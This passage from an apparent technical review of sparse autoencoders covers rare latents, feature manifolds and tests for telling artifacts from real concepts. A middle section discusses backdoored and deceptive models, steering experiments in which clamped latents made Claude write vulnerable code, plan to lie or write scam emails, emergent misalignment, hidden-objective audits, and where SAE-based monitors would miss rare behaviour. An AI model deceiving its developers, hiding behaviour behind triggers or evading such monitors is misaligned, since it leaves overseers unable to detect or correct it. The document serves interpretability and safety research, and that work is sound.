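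Other concepts, such as the time of day, vary continuously. Their activations may form a curve or surface, which Michaud and colleagues call a feature manifold. When they trained ReLU SAEs on points from a circle, the SAEs could lower their loss by using more latents, each active on a shorter arc. The loss levelled off only after the SAEs used dozens of latents.

A common manifold can leave fewer latents for rare concepts. Suppose that the manifold is active on a fraction $p$ of tokens, and that the loss on it falls as $n^{-\beta}$, where $n$ is the number of latents representing it. One more latent then reduces the average loss by about $p\,\beta\,n^{-(1+\beta)}$. If $p$ is 10% and $\beta$ is 0.1, it takes about 35,000 latents before this reduction falls to $10^{-7}$. Ignoring the sparsity penalty, a simple concept with a density of $10^{-7}$ becomes the better use of a latent only after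 that point.

How much the loss of 35,000 latents to the manifold matters depends on how many other concepts need latents. If concept frequencies follow Zipf's law and the most common concept appears on 10% of tokens, a million concepts have densities above $10^{-7}$, and the manifold takes about 3% of the latents. If frequencies instead fall as $i^{-1.5}$, where $i$ is a concept's frequency rank, only 10,000 concepts are that common, and the manifold takes 78%.

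Michaud and colleagues derive the general condition for frequencies that fall as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, when every concept has the same loss curve $n^{-\beta}$. If $\alpha<\beta$, the number of concepts found grows in proportion to $N$. If $\beta<\alpha$, it grows only as

$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)} ,$$

so the share of latents that find a new concept tends toward zero. With $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=0.1$, a tenfold increase in latents finds only about 5.4 times as many concepts.

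In another simulation, only the most common concept was a manifold and $\alpha$ was 0.5. When $\beta$ was much smaller than $\alpha$, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million concepts. Nearly all the other latents went to that manifold. None of them would be dead, so counting dead latents would not reveal the problem.

### Do real SAEs waste latents in this way?

Michaud and colleagues leave this question open, because nobody knows the true frequencies of a model's concepts or the shapes of its manifolds. Their evidence is mixed, but on balance it suggests the problem may be mild.

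To estimate $\alpha$, Michaud and colleagues ranked the latents of two SAEs from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's open collection, by how often they fire. Between ranks 100 and 10,000, the frequencies fell with exponents of −0.57 and −0.74. They take this to suggest an $\alpha$ of about 0.5 to 0.7. But they define the exponent as $-(1+\alpha)$, so $\alpha$ would be between −0.43 and −0.26. A negative $\alpha$ is below any positive $\beta$ and would put these SAEs in the harmless regime, at least over this range of ranks. The frequencies of rarer concepts could fall faster.

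A more speculative estimate, from how quickly language models improve with size, puts $\alpha$ between 0.07 and 0.34.

$\beta$ depends on the shape of the manifold. On hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, it was only about 0.05, and the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents. If real manifolds look like this, SAEs would waste latents even at the speculative estimates of $\alpha$. But real concepts can usually vary in strength, which fills in the space between the sphere and its centre. When Michaud and colleagues let the strength vary, the loss levelled off once an SAE had about two latents per dimension, one for each direction along each axis. They consider this probably the strongest argument against SAEs wasting latents in this way.

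If latents crowd onto one manifold, their dictionary directions should be close together. Few latents in the Gemma Scope SAEs had such close neighbours, though some SAEs had between 10 and 100 latents with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour. In one SAE that Michaud and colleagues examined, one latent in each of these pairs never fired over more than 250 million tokens. Many of the live latents fired on single digits or letters. The researchers wonder whether the SAE had started to cover a manifold and training then killed one latent of each pair to lower L0.

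An SAE for the image model Inception-v1 had many more close neighbours, but it used an L1 penalty, so these may be duplicates rather than evidence of a manifold.

### Training on a chosen domain

If a rare concept is concentrated in one kind of text, training on that text makes the concept common. Suppose a physics concept has a density of $10^{-7}$ in general text and occurs only in physics writing, which makes up 0.1% of the corpus. Its density within physics writing is $10^{-4}$. A sample of 14 million physics tokens contains about 1,400 occurrences, while the same amount of general text contains one or two.

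Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, use this idea to train what they call specialized SAEs:

1. Start with a small set of examples from the domain.
2. Search the language model's training corpus for similar text.
3. Continue training a general SAE on the results.

For physics, a search seeded with 9,200 tokens of examples retrieved 13.9 million tokens of text. Searching by meaning worked better than searching by keywords. At the same L0, the resulting SAE for Gemma 2B preserved the model's predictions on physics papers better than an SAE given further training on general text.

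To check for rare concepts, Muhamed and colleagues listed the ten output tokens that each latent promotes most. The specialized SAE's lists covered a much larger share of the rare tokens in physics papers, and many of these were physics terms. This is encouraging but indirect evidence, since a latent can promote a rare word without reliably detecting the concept behind it.

They also tested a practical use on a classifier that tells professors from nurses by their biographies. In its training data, all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so it learned to rely on gender. Removing gender-related latents from a general SAE raised accuracy on the worst-performing group from 24.4% to 76.0%, and doing the same with a specialized SAE raised it to 88.5%. After they retrained the classifier, the difference between the SAEs nearly disappeared, at 89.0% against 89.5%. The specialized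 SAE had more latents active on this task, 908 against 602, but gender is a common concept in biographies. The result is therefore better evidence for domain training than for the method's ability to reach very rare concepts.

*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) reports a similar benefit for medicine. SAEs trained only on medical text had more specific and more interpretable latents than the medical latents in Gemma Scope. The paper also concludes that a domain SAE of reasonable size can learn every concept the domain requires, because little structure remains in the residual. This doesn't follow for rare concepts, because a concept found on one medical token in a million adds almost nothing to the average residual, whether or not the SAE has learned it.

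Domain training also affects how densities should be interpreted. In the physics example, a latent that detects its concept perfectly would have a density of $10^{-4}$ on physics papers but $10^{-7}$ on general text, where it could easily be counted as dead in a 10-million-token test. The densities of a specialized SAE should therefore be measured on text from its own domain.

### Giving rare examples more weight

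Choosing a domain requires knowing where to look. A more general method is to give extra weight to the tokens that the SAE reconstructs badly. Muhamed and colleagues do this by replacing the average loss over a batch with a tilted loss,

$$\frac{1}{t}\log\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}e^{\,t\,\mathcal{L}_i}\Big),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the ordinary loss on token $i$ and $N$ is now the number of tokens in the batch. As $t$ approaches zero, this becomes the ordinary average. As $t$ grows, it approaches the largest loss in the batch. Each token's gradient gets a weight proportional to $e^{t\mathcal{L}_i}$, so with $t=5$, a token with a loss of 2 counts about 150 times as much as one with a loss of 1.

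In a small SAE for a model trained on children's stories, a very large $t$ lowered the error on rare tokens but slightly raised the average error. In the physics SAEs, tilting increased the share of rare tokens among the tokens that the latents promote. It also made Claude's explanations of the latents better at predicting when the latents fire, which domain training alone did not do.

The tilted SAEs learned broader latents, which catch more rare cases but give less precise control over any one concept. The exponential can make training unstable, and many latents can become inactive at very high or very low L0. A large loss also doesn't prove that a token contains a rare concept, since the activation may be noisy or unusually large.

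Ghosh and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they changed the data instead of the loss. They repeatedly chose the activation farthest from those already selected, which favours unusual ones. Compared with random sampling, this produced latents that a language model could explain better in 79% of comparisons, but it worsened reconstruction. For Gemma 2 2B, the chosen activations had norms 19% to 29% larger than average, so the method may select for large norms as much as for rare content.

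*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) introduces BeFOND, a method that changes how quickly rare latents learn. Under plain gradient descent, the average update to a latent's direction is proportional to how often the latent fires, so a latent with a density of $10^{-7}$ learns 10,000 times more slowly than one with a density of $10^{-3}$. BeFOND in effect divides each update by the latent's expected activity, so that rare and common latents learn at the same rate. Adam already does some of this. BeFOND also replaces the encoder with a repeated calculation in which latents compete to explain the input. Rare latents still have few examples to learn from, however, and a direction learned from eight firings will be noisy.

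BeFOND recovered concepts, including the rarer ones, more accurately than standard SAEs on the artificial data of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso. On Gemma 2 2B, a BeFOND dictionary with 524,000 latents trained on about 6 million tokens detected known concepts with single latents as well as Gemma Scope SAEs trained on 8 billion. But neither test covers the densities in question here. The artificial data contain no concepts nearly that rare, and a concept with a density of $10^{-7}$ would be expected to appear less than once in 6 million tokens.

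## Would safety-relevant behaviour show up in rare latents?

In the best-documented cases, the latents that control unsafe behaviour are fairly general and represent concepts common in ordinary text, such as sarcasm, villains and secrecy. But the methods that found them would probably have missed a latent that fires on one token in ten million, so a rare latent for a specific danger could still exist.

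### Why a rare latent could matter

A dangerous behaviour may occur on very few tokens. Suppose someone trains a model to write insecure code only when the prompt contains a certain phrase, and the phrase occurs once in a billion tokens. A test on 10 million tokens has a 1% chance of including the phrase. A model that deceives its developers only in unusual situations would be similarly hard to catch.

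A latent for such a behaviour would look worthless by the usual measures. If its density were $10^{-7}$ and removing it raised the language model's loss by 5 on every token where it fires, the average loss would rise by only 0.0000005. The latent might also not fire at all in a 10-million-token test, in which case it would be counted as dead. Anyone who pruned the rarest latents to save computation could delete it without noticing a change.

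Training may also damage such a latent. A latent with a density of $10^{-8}$ fires so rarely that, for most of a run, AuxK treats it as dead and trains it to reconstruct whatever the rest of the dictionary has missed.

However, keeping every latent won't help if a trigger phrase never appears in the SAE's training text, because no latent can learn to detect it. The argument against pruning therefore applies to concepts that are common enough for the SAE to learn but whose latents fire too rarely to pass a density test.

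Some concepts probably fall in that range. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025; a different group from the Wang and colleagues who studied attention outputs) trained an SAE for OpenAI's GPT-4o on 136 billion tokens. A concept with a density of $10^{-8}$ would occur about 1,360 times in that much text, which may be enough for the SAE to learn it, but a 10-million-token test would still usually miss it.

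### Three meanings of "rare"

A latent's density depends on the text, and a behaviour can be rare even when the latent for it is not. It helps to separate three cases:

- **Rare in the SAE's training text.** This limits what the SAE can learn, and it is what a density histogram usually measures.
- **Rare in deployment.** This determines how often a monitor would see the latent fire while people use the model.
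- **Rare in the model's own behaviour.** A latent for deception may fire whenever a user asks about a spy novel, even if the model almost never deceives anyone.

One latent found in Claude 3 Sonnet is probably much more active in deployment than in the SAE's training data. It seems to represent dialogue and the idea of an assistant. Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs without any text in the chat format that people use with Claude, but this latent was still one of several that fire on a wide variety of chat prompts. When they forced it to a strongly negative value, Claude stopped describing itself as an AI and said it was a person. The latent's density on web pages would greatly understate how much the model uses it in conversation.

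A topic can also be common in the training text but rare in use. News articles often discuss biological weapons, for example, but few people ask a coding assistant about them. A secret trigger phrase may be absent from both the training text and normal use but appear in every prompt an attacker sends.

A latent that never fires on 10 million tokens of web pages could fire in most conversations, so anyone who prunes a dictionary should measure latent densities on deployment text as well as on the SAE's training text.

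### Safety-related latents in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues found latents for many potentially harmful topics, including backdoors in code, bioweapons, manipulation and power-seeking. They mostly searched by giving the model prompts about a topic and looking at which latents fired most strongly. They often excluded latents that also fired on unrelated prompts.

They then tested whether the latents affect behaviour by clamping them. Clamping sets a latent to a chosen value on every token and leaves the other latents and the reconstruction residual unchanged. The next table gives some of the results, with each clamped value shown as a multiple of the highest value they observed for that latent.

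| Latent | Width of the SAE | Clamped to | Effect on Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security vulnerabilities in code | 1 million | 5 times | Wrote code with a buffer overflow |
| Secrecy | 1 million | 5 times | Planned to lie to the user and keep a secret |
| Internal conflict | 1 million | 2 times | Admitted that it could not really forget a word, after normally claiming to |
| Scam emails | 34 million | 10 times | Wrote a scam email that it would normally refuse to write |

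Templeton and colleagues don't give densities for these latents, but the width of the SAE gives some indication. In their tests on cities, foods and other named things, the smallest dictionary mostly covered concepts mentioned at least once in a million tokens. If the same holds for abstract concepts, the first three latents in the table probably represent concepts at least that common.

Some of the more alarming latents come from the largest dictionary, where the threshold was about one in 12 million. One fires on descriptions of people who hide their strength until the right moment, and another on "treacherous turns", in which someone reveals their true goals after gaining power. These latents could be rarer, but a wide dictionary also contains many latents for common concepts. The examples that activate them are also quite ordinary, such as film characters waiting for revenge and companies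 that add advertisements once they dominate a market.

The steering results show that these directions can change Claude's behaviour, but not that Claude behaves this way on its own. Templeton and colleagues usually had to clamp a latent outside its observed range to get an interesting effect. They also warn that a model can represent the concept of lying without lying. For example, when they asked Claude questions like "How do you feel?", the most active latents included one for AI that escapes human control. Claude may use such a latent to explain that it is harmless.

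### Latents behind emergent misalignment

Wang and colleagues had models that really did misbehave. They studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or wrong medical advice, makes it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Their search worked as follows:

1. Train an SAE with 2.1 million latents on GPT-4o's activations before any chat training.
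2. Run the chat model on 44 test prompts before and after the harmful fine-tuning.
3. Keep the 1,000 latents whose average activation rose most.
4. Steer the original model with each of them by adding its dictionary direction to the activations.
5. Keep the ten that produce the most misaligned answers while leaving the text coherent.

The strongest was latent #10, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" latent. In ordinary text, it fires most strongly on quotes from morally questionable characters. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and subtracting it suppressed such answers in the misaligned models. Most of the other nine relate to sarcasm or fiction.

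Wang and colleagues give no density for latent #10. Their SAE has 64 active latents out of 2.1 million, so the average density is about $3\times10^{-5}$. Many of the ten latents represent properties shared by long stretches of a document, so they are unlikely to be among the rarest.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on density. It repeated the search on four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. The strongest latent, in Gemma 3 27B, fires on attempts to put an assistant into an "evil" mode. Steering with it produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning.

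They then took 23 latents that could cause misalignment and ranked a million web documents by how strongly each latent fired on them. Between the top 1,000 and the top 30,000 documents, the average activation fell by a factor of 3 to 15. It was still above zero, which suggests that each latent fired in at least 3% of the documents. If a document has 1,000 tokens on average, that puts each latent's density at $3\times10^{-5}$ or higher, at least 300 times the density of the ultralow-density cluster. (The sample contained equal numbers of documents from 24 topics, so the figure for ordinary web text could differ somewhat.)

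Vetter and colleagues also found no significant correlation between how often a latent fires and how much misalignment it can cause ($r=0.17$, $p=0.43$). With only 23 latents, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.26 to 0.54, so a moderate correlation is still possible. All 23 latents seem to fire fairly often, so the result can't be extended to latents that are hundreds of times rarer.

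A more basic reason these experiments don't settle the question is that both groups selected latents by their average activation over all tokens, which favours common ones. If fine-tuning makes a rare latent fire with a value of 10 on one token in 10,000, its average rises by 0.001. A common latent whose average goes from 1.00 to 1.01 has ten times the increase and would rank far above it.

Emergent misalignment also affects answers to many different prompts. If a model misbehaved only after a secret phrase, and none of the 44 prompts contained it, the search would miss the behaviour.

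### Can auditors find a hidden behaviour with an SAE?

In an alignment audit, investigators look for a hidden behaviour or goal that someone has deliberately trained into a model. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes an audit in which three of four teams found the hidden objective. SAEs were only one of the methods available, so the result doesn't show how much SAEs contributed.

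*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) separates the effects of the tools more clearly. The benchmark contains 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. Most of the models do not readily disclose their behaviour. An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigates each model with ordinary chat and at most one type of extra tool, then makes ten guesses about the behaviour.

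With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts. The best tool, which used another model to write many varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of target.

This is evidence against SAEs as an auditing tool, but it is weaker evidence about rare latents. The SAE tool ran each model on 50 generic prompts and listed the 50 most active latents at each token. A latent for hostility to AI regulation is unlikely to fire on a prompt about something else. The tool also discarded tokens whose latents had no common theme, so it could easily have missed a single unusual latent among 49 ordinary ones.

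An important latent can also fire but rank low by activation. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The latents for the Los Angeles Lakers and for California were among the five that mattered most to the answer, but they ranked 70th and 97th by activation.

The agent was another weak point. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent sometimes ignored or misread good evidence from a tool. Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, and a more capable agent might do better with the same list of latents.

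### Is rarity the reason SAEs miss things?

Two other negative results help to separate rarity from the choice of training data and from weaknesses of the SAE itself.

A chat model's decision to refuse a request depends heavily on a single direction in its activations. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* (Kissane et al., 2024) found that SAEs trained on web text represented this direction poorly, while SAEs trained on chat conversations did much better. Refusals are common in chat but rare on web pages, so the problem was their rarity in the training text.

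In 2025, Google DeepMind compared ways of detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those used to train the detectors. Linear probes on the model's activations worked almost perfectly. Probes on a small number of SAE latents did clearly worse on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

The training data therefore seems to explain about half of this failure. The rest could come from the method. Linear probes also did worse when they received the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations, so the SAE had lost some of the relevant information. But harmful requests may still have been rare in the chat data. Training another SAE on data with many more harmful requests would show whether rarity explains the remaining gap.

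The comparison with probes is uneven because researchers train probes on labelled examples and can make half of them harmful, however rare harmful requests are in ordinary text. An SAE has to find the same concept without labels, at whatever frequency it occurs. A probe is the better choice when someone already knows what to look for, but an SAE may be more useful for finding a danger that nobody has thought to label.

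SAEs may also help when there are very few examples. Templeton and colleagues took seven cases where steering Claude with a latent had worked, and tried steering with directions computed from one or two pairs of examples instead. These directions worked about as well in two cases and failed in the other five. The comparison overstates the advantage of latents because it left out any cases where steering with a latent had failed.

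### Could general latents cover rare behaviour?

A rare behaviour may show up in common latents. A model that hides a mistake from its developers in a way no text has described might still use general concepts such as deceit and secrecy. Those concepts are common in fiction and news, so an SAE can learn them from ordinary text.

Templeton and colleagues hope that an SAE trained on general discussion of a danger will also detect specific instances of it, and there is some evidence for this. The latent for security vulnerabilities in Claude 3 Sonnet fires on both abstract discussion of the subject and specific flaws in code. It also fires on images of people bypassing security measures, although the SAE was trained only on text.

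Latent #10 gives more direct support. When Wang and colleagues made 5% of the fine-tuning data harmful, the latent became substantially more active while the score on the standard misalignment test was still zero. The score rose only once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The latent was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. That model scored zero on the standard test but showed more deception in other tests.

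A latent that sounds general may be narrower than its label, though. For example, Claude's latent for errors in code fires on a misspelled variable name but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence.

Absorption could create a more serious gap. A latent for falsified test results could absorb part of the concept of deceit, just as the "short" latent of Chanin and colleagues absorbed part of "starts with S". The general deceit latent would then not fire on falsified test results, and pruning the specific latent would remove the only one that does. The sparsity pressure in training is enough to cause this, without any complicated deception by the model.

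It is an open question whether absorption affects latents for deceit. One could test this by training a linear probe for deceit, collecting the texts it flags, and checking which of them don't activate the general deceit latent.

### What each view implies for monitoring

Even if rare latents matter, raising an alarm whenever one fires isn't practical. Suppose a dictionary has a million latents, each with a density of $10^{-7}$. Together they fire about once every ten tokens, so a 500-token answer would set off about 50 alarms. Someone has to identify the relevant latents in advance, and that takes a lot of text. Collecting 20 examples of one such latent requires about 200 million tokens, or 2 billion at a density of $10^{-8}$.

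Once someone has identified a dangerous rare latent, however, it is easy to monitor. In a service that processes a billion tokens a day, a latent with a density of $10^{-8}$ fires about ten times, so a person can read every case.

If general latents are enough, a monitor needs only a few of them, and pruning the rare ones does little harm. However, the monitor would raise many false alarms. A latent with a density of $3\times10^{-5}$ would fire 30,000 times a day in the same service, mostly on stories, jokes and news.

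Even a good detector has this problem when the behaviour is rare. Latent #10 separates jailbreak prompts that give the model an evil persona from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.96, so a random jailbreak of this type has a 96% chance of activating the latent more strongly than a random harmless prompt. If a threshold caught 90% of these jailbreaks and flagged 5% of harmless prompts, and one prompt in 10,000 were such a jailbreak, only about one flagged prompt in 560 would be a jailbreak.

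General latents are better suited to comparing two versions of a model. Averaging over many prompts removes most of the noise from individual texts, which is why latent #10 could reveal a small amount of bad training data. But averaging would also hide a single act of sabotage.

On either view, changing the SAE's training text is probably more worthwhile than adding latents. Suppose a behaviour has a density of $10^{-8}$ in a corpus of 8 billion tokens, so it occurs on about 80 tokens. Adding 800,000 tokens of examples, with the behaviour present on a tenth of those tokens, adds 80,000 occurrences and makes the corpus only 0.01% larger. This works only for behaviours that someone can describe or provoke. For other behaviours, the safest policy is to keep a rare latent until it has also failed to fire on chat logs and on attempts to make the model misbehave.

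## What evidence separates an artifact from a rare concept?

The most direct test is to collect new text about the concept a latent seems to detect, and check that the latent fires on it but not on similar text without the concept. Other tests use the latent's training history, its weights, other training runs and its effect on the model. Any of these tests can mislead, so the decision to keep or discard a rare latent has to rest on several of them.

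If a rarely firing latent is an artifact, training left it with an arbitrary direction and a high threshold, and it fires when an unusual activation happens to push it past that threshold. If it represents a rare concept, it responds to something the model represents but few texts contain. Some latents may fit neither description well because they capture part of a real structure that another training run would divide differently.

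### Does the latent fire on new text about its concept?

Bricken and colleagues ran this test on some common latents. For the Arabic script latent, they scored each token by how much more likely it was in Arabic text than in the dataset as a whole. Arabic script made up 81% of the tokens on which the latent fired, about 600 times its share of the training data. An artifact's activations should not be concentrated on one concept in this way.

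The latent also missed some Arabic, such as the prefix "al-", which another Arabic latent fired on. Failure to fire on part of a concept is therefore weak evidence that a latent is an artifact. Firing on unrelated text is stronger evidence, especially if the activation is strong. Only 25% of the Arabic latent's weakest activations were on Arabic script, compared with 98% of those above 5. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) recommends ignoring activations below a minimum size, because a weak one probably means the latent has detected nothing.

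Activation size is particularly useful evidence for rare latents. Suppose a latent detects nothing and its pre-activation follows a normal distribution. If it fires once in ten million tokens, its threshold is 5.2 standard deviations above the mean, and when it fires, its pre-activation exceeds the threshold by only about 0.2 standard deviations on average. Activations far above the threshold are therefore hard to explain as noise, unless the distribution has heavy tails.

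If a latent has never fired, there are no examples to suggest a concept, but its dictionary direction can still suggest one. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, sampled 1,850 latents for Gemma 2 2B that a public database listed as dead. They tried to revive each one as follows:

1. Find the output tokens that the latent promotes or suppresses most.
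2. Have a language model write 150 sentences based on descriptions of those tokens.
3. Make another 1,450 prompts by combining the tokens at random.
4. Run all the prompts and check whether the latent fires on any of them.

This activated 62% of the residual-stream latents but only 9.1% of the MLP latents. The "dead" label was clearly wrong for many of these latents. Accidental firing can't easily explain the result, since a latent with a density of $10^{-7}$ would have only about a 0.3% chance of firing at all across 1,600 ordinary 20-token prompts.

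The successful cases are weaker evidence that the latents detect rare concepts. In 73% of them, the prompt was only a start-of-text marker and a single token. A token with no context is an unusual input, and the latent may have responded to that. Only 70 latents fired on one of the written sentences. Two good checks would be to put the same token in the middle of a normal sentence and to run each latent on prompts made for a different latent.

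The test is stricter if it includes near misses, which are inputs that resemble the concept but aren't examples of it. If a latent seems to detect DNA sequences, researchers should also test it on random strings of capital letters, protein sequences and ordinary prose about genetics. If it fires on all of them, it may still detect something, but the label "DNA" is wrong.

### Does its density settle during training?

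A useless latent should fire less often as training continues, while the firing rate of a latent that detects a rare concept should level off near the concept's frequency. When Bricken and colleagues trained for longer, more latents in the ultralow-density cluster stopped firing. This is evidence that the cluster is mostly artifacts, but it doesn't show which latents are exceptions.

For a single latent, neither a falling nor a steady density is enough to tell an artifact from a rare concept. A detector may start out firing on every early keyboard instrument and end up firing only on harpsichords, so its density drops as it improves. The pre-act loss could also keep a useless latent firing at a constant rate, and many training recipes reduce the learning rate to zero at the end, which stops any decline.

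Measuring the change takes a lot of text. For example, detecting a drop in density from $10^{-7}$ to $5\times10^{-8}$ might mean running 400 million tokens through each of two checkpoints and comparing about 40 firings with about 20.

Once researchers suspect that a latent represents a particular concept, they can test this with less work by running the same few hundred passages about the concept through every checkpoint. A latent that detects the concept should fire on more of the passages as training continues, or keep firing on a stable subset, whereas a dying latent should stop firing on them one by one.

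### What do the weights show when there are few firings?

The dot product of a latent's encoder row and dictionary direction can be computed even if the latent never fires, and it should be near 1 for a latent that works. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses a similar test, counting a latent as alive only if the cosine similarity between the two vectors exceeds 0.1. The similarities fell into two well-separated groups, so the exact cutoff made little difference.

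The cosine similarity between a latent's encoder and decoder vectors can mislead if the SAE starts with matched weights. The two vectors of a latent that never gets a gradient then stay parallel, so a similarity that has hardly moved from 1 is suspicious. In *Tokenized SAEs*, the dead latents were almost exactly the ones with a high cosine similarity. A low similarity is suspicious if the vectors started out unrelated. Comparing the weights with their initial values is therefore better than using a fixed cutoff.

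A large negative bias is even less informative by itself. The latents in the ultralow-density cluster have one, but a good detector of a rare concept also needs one to keep noise from activating it.

Weights can also suggest what a latent does. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, compute two scores for each token $t$ in the language model's vocabulary:

$$\mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{e}_t \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{u}_t .$$

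Here $\mathbf{e}_t$ is the vector that represents token $t$ as an input, and $\mathbf{u}_t$ is the vector the model uses to predict it. The first score estimates whether the token activates latent $i$. The second estimates whether the latent makes the token more likely to come next, though the formula leaves out a normalisation step. Neither score requires any text, so in principle both work for a latent that has never fired.

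A latent passes the semantic test if its ten highest-scoring tokens have similar spellings and similar embeddings, and the scores are concentrated on a few tokens. About 24% of latents in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in Gemma 2 9B passed by the prediction score. When a language model was given the token lists without the labels, its judgments mostly matched the classification.

Failing this test is weak evidence that a latent is an artifact. About three-quarters of all latents fail, and the exact share depends on the thresholds, which Liu and Deng set at the median of each measure in one chosen layer. A latent for a real concept, such as concealing a mistake, can fail because the concept has no small family of related spellings. Other latents can fail because they mainly affect where the next layer attends, which a list of tokens can't show.

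The right score also depends on the layer. In the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, many latents passed on the input score and almost none on the prediction score, while in the late layers the reverse was true. A researcher who checked only predicted tokens would dismiss most latents in the early layers.

Passing is more informative, because an arbitrary dictionary direction is unlikely to promote ten variants of one word. But a coherent list of predicted tokens shows only what the latent would do if it fired. The list is most useful for choosing what to try in the text test.

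### Does another training run find the same latent?

If a latent depends on an accident of the initial weights, a second SAE trained with a different random seed shouldn't contain it. A latent for a real concept should be more likely to reappear.

Paulo and Belrose, in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured how many latents recur. They paired the latents of two SAEs one to one to maximize average cosine similarity, once using encoder rows and once using dictionary directions. They counted a latent as shared if both methods gave it the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7. Only 42% of latents were shared for Pythia-160M, in SAEs with 32,768 latents, and 30% for Llama 3 8B, in SAEs with 131,072. Even with nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of latents appeared in only one.

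Agreement between SAEs depends on a latent's density, but the relationship isn't simple. Over 10 million tokens, the rarest latents were shared by no other SAE, and the most frequent were shared by all. But many unshared latents fired more often than the typical shared one, and Paulo and Belrose note that firing frequency seemed to decrease as average similarity rose. A latent with a density of $10^{-7}$ would fire about once in this sample, so the sample is too small to distinguish well among the rarest latents.

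Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders on GPT-2 and estimated how often each latent recurs across them. About 52% of latents were what they call stable, with a match in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% were unstable, with a match in at most 5%. The unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens on average and the stable ones on 0.44%. This again links rarity to instability, but even the unstable latents fired about 18,000 times as often as those in the ultralow-density cluster.

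**Failure to recur** is weak evidence of an artifact, because both SAEs may have found the same concept but had too few examples to learn its direction accurately. If each learned direction has a cosine similarity of $c$ with the true one and the errors are independent, the two learned directions have a similarity of about $c^2$. Under the rough model used earlier for 8 billion tokens, a weak concept with a density of $10^{-7}$ gives $c=0.82$, so $c^2$ is 0.67. The 0.7 threshold would then classify the concept as unshared even though both SAEs had learned it.

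Some evidence suggests partial recovery of this kind. In Ghosh and colleagues' shortest BatchTopK run, only 2% of latents counted as recovered, but the encoder and decoder matchings still gave the same partner for 67%. The partners were not always meaningful. In a ReLU autoencoder, a latent for medical terms was matched, with moderate similarity, to one for mathematical expressions and code.

Several concepts may also share a small subspace, which different SAEs can divide in different ways. Gerasimov and colleagues showed this with 100 artificial concepts in 32 dimensions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but their latents for the 20 in the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2, the unstable latents of different SAEs also spanned similar subspaces. Discarding all unstable latents would therefore probably remove real information,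 though these results don't prove that every unstable latent arises this way.

Unshared latents can also be easy to interpret. Paulo and Belrose found one that responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its explanation scored 0.865 out of 1 on an automated test, but the latent's closest match in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to fragments of words.

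Agreement across seeds is weaker evidence of a rare concept than it seems, because a fault in the training method can also recur with every seed, as in Nanda's ultra-rare cluster. Training longer doesn't solve this, because the fault can still recur.

Two SAEs can also agree on an error because they were trained on the same data. Paulo and Belrose gave every SAE the same data in the same order. If a concept occurs only 80 times in that data, both SAEs estimate its direction from the same 80 examples and can make the same mistake. Their estimates may then be much closer to each other than either is to the true direction.

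In a stricter comparison, Bricken and colleagues trained two language models from different seeds, then trained an SAE on each using different tokens. On the same 41 million tokens, the median correlation between a latent's activations and those of its closest counterpart was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. But they call this the "most minimal version of universality" because the models shared an architecture and a dataset. They also left the ultralow-density latents out of their analysis, so the result is evidence only about the ordinary latents.

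### Does removing the latent matter more than an equal change?

If a latent represents a concept that the model uses, changing the latent should affect the model's predictions. But moving an activation in any direction can make predictions somewhat worse, so the effect should be compared with that of an equally large change in another direction.

In April 2024, Anthropic reported such a comparison for an SAE on a four-layer language model. On tokens where a latent fired, the researchers set its value to zero or doubled it, then compared the resulting rise in the model's loss with the effect of other changes of equal length. They also used a stronger baseline than random directions, because some directions hardly vary in normal use and probably matter little to the model, while an SAE's latents concentrate on directions that do vary. The preliminary results generally supported the view that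 latents have an unusually large influence on the model's output.

The effect of removing a rare latent should be measured only on the tokens where it fires and the tokens just after them, because an average over ordinary text would hide almost any effect. If the latent is an artifact, removing it should do no more harm than an equally large change along a comparable direction. Removing it might even improve the model's predictions, since the latent had been adding an arbitrary vector.

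Liu and Deng took latents that passed their semantic test and removed each one on the prompt that activated it most. As a control, they then removed a latent that had failed the test, had a dictionary direction of similar length and fired at the same position. In 88–100% of pairs, depending on the model and layer, removing the semantic latent changed the score of its top token more. This is good evidence that the token lists predict real effects. However, the two removals may still differ in size, because one latent may fire more strongly than the other.

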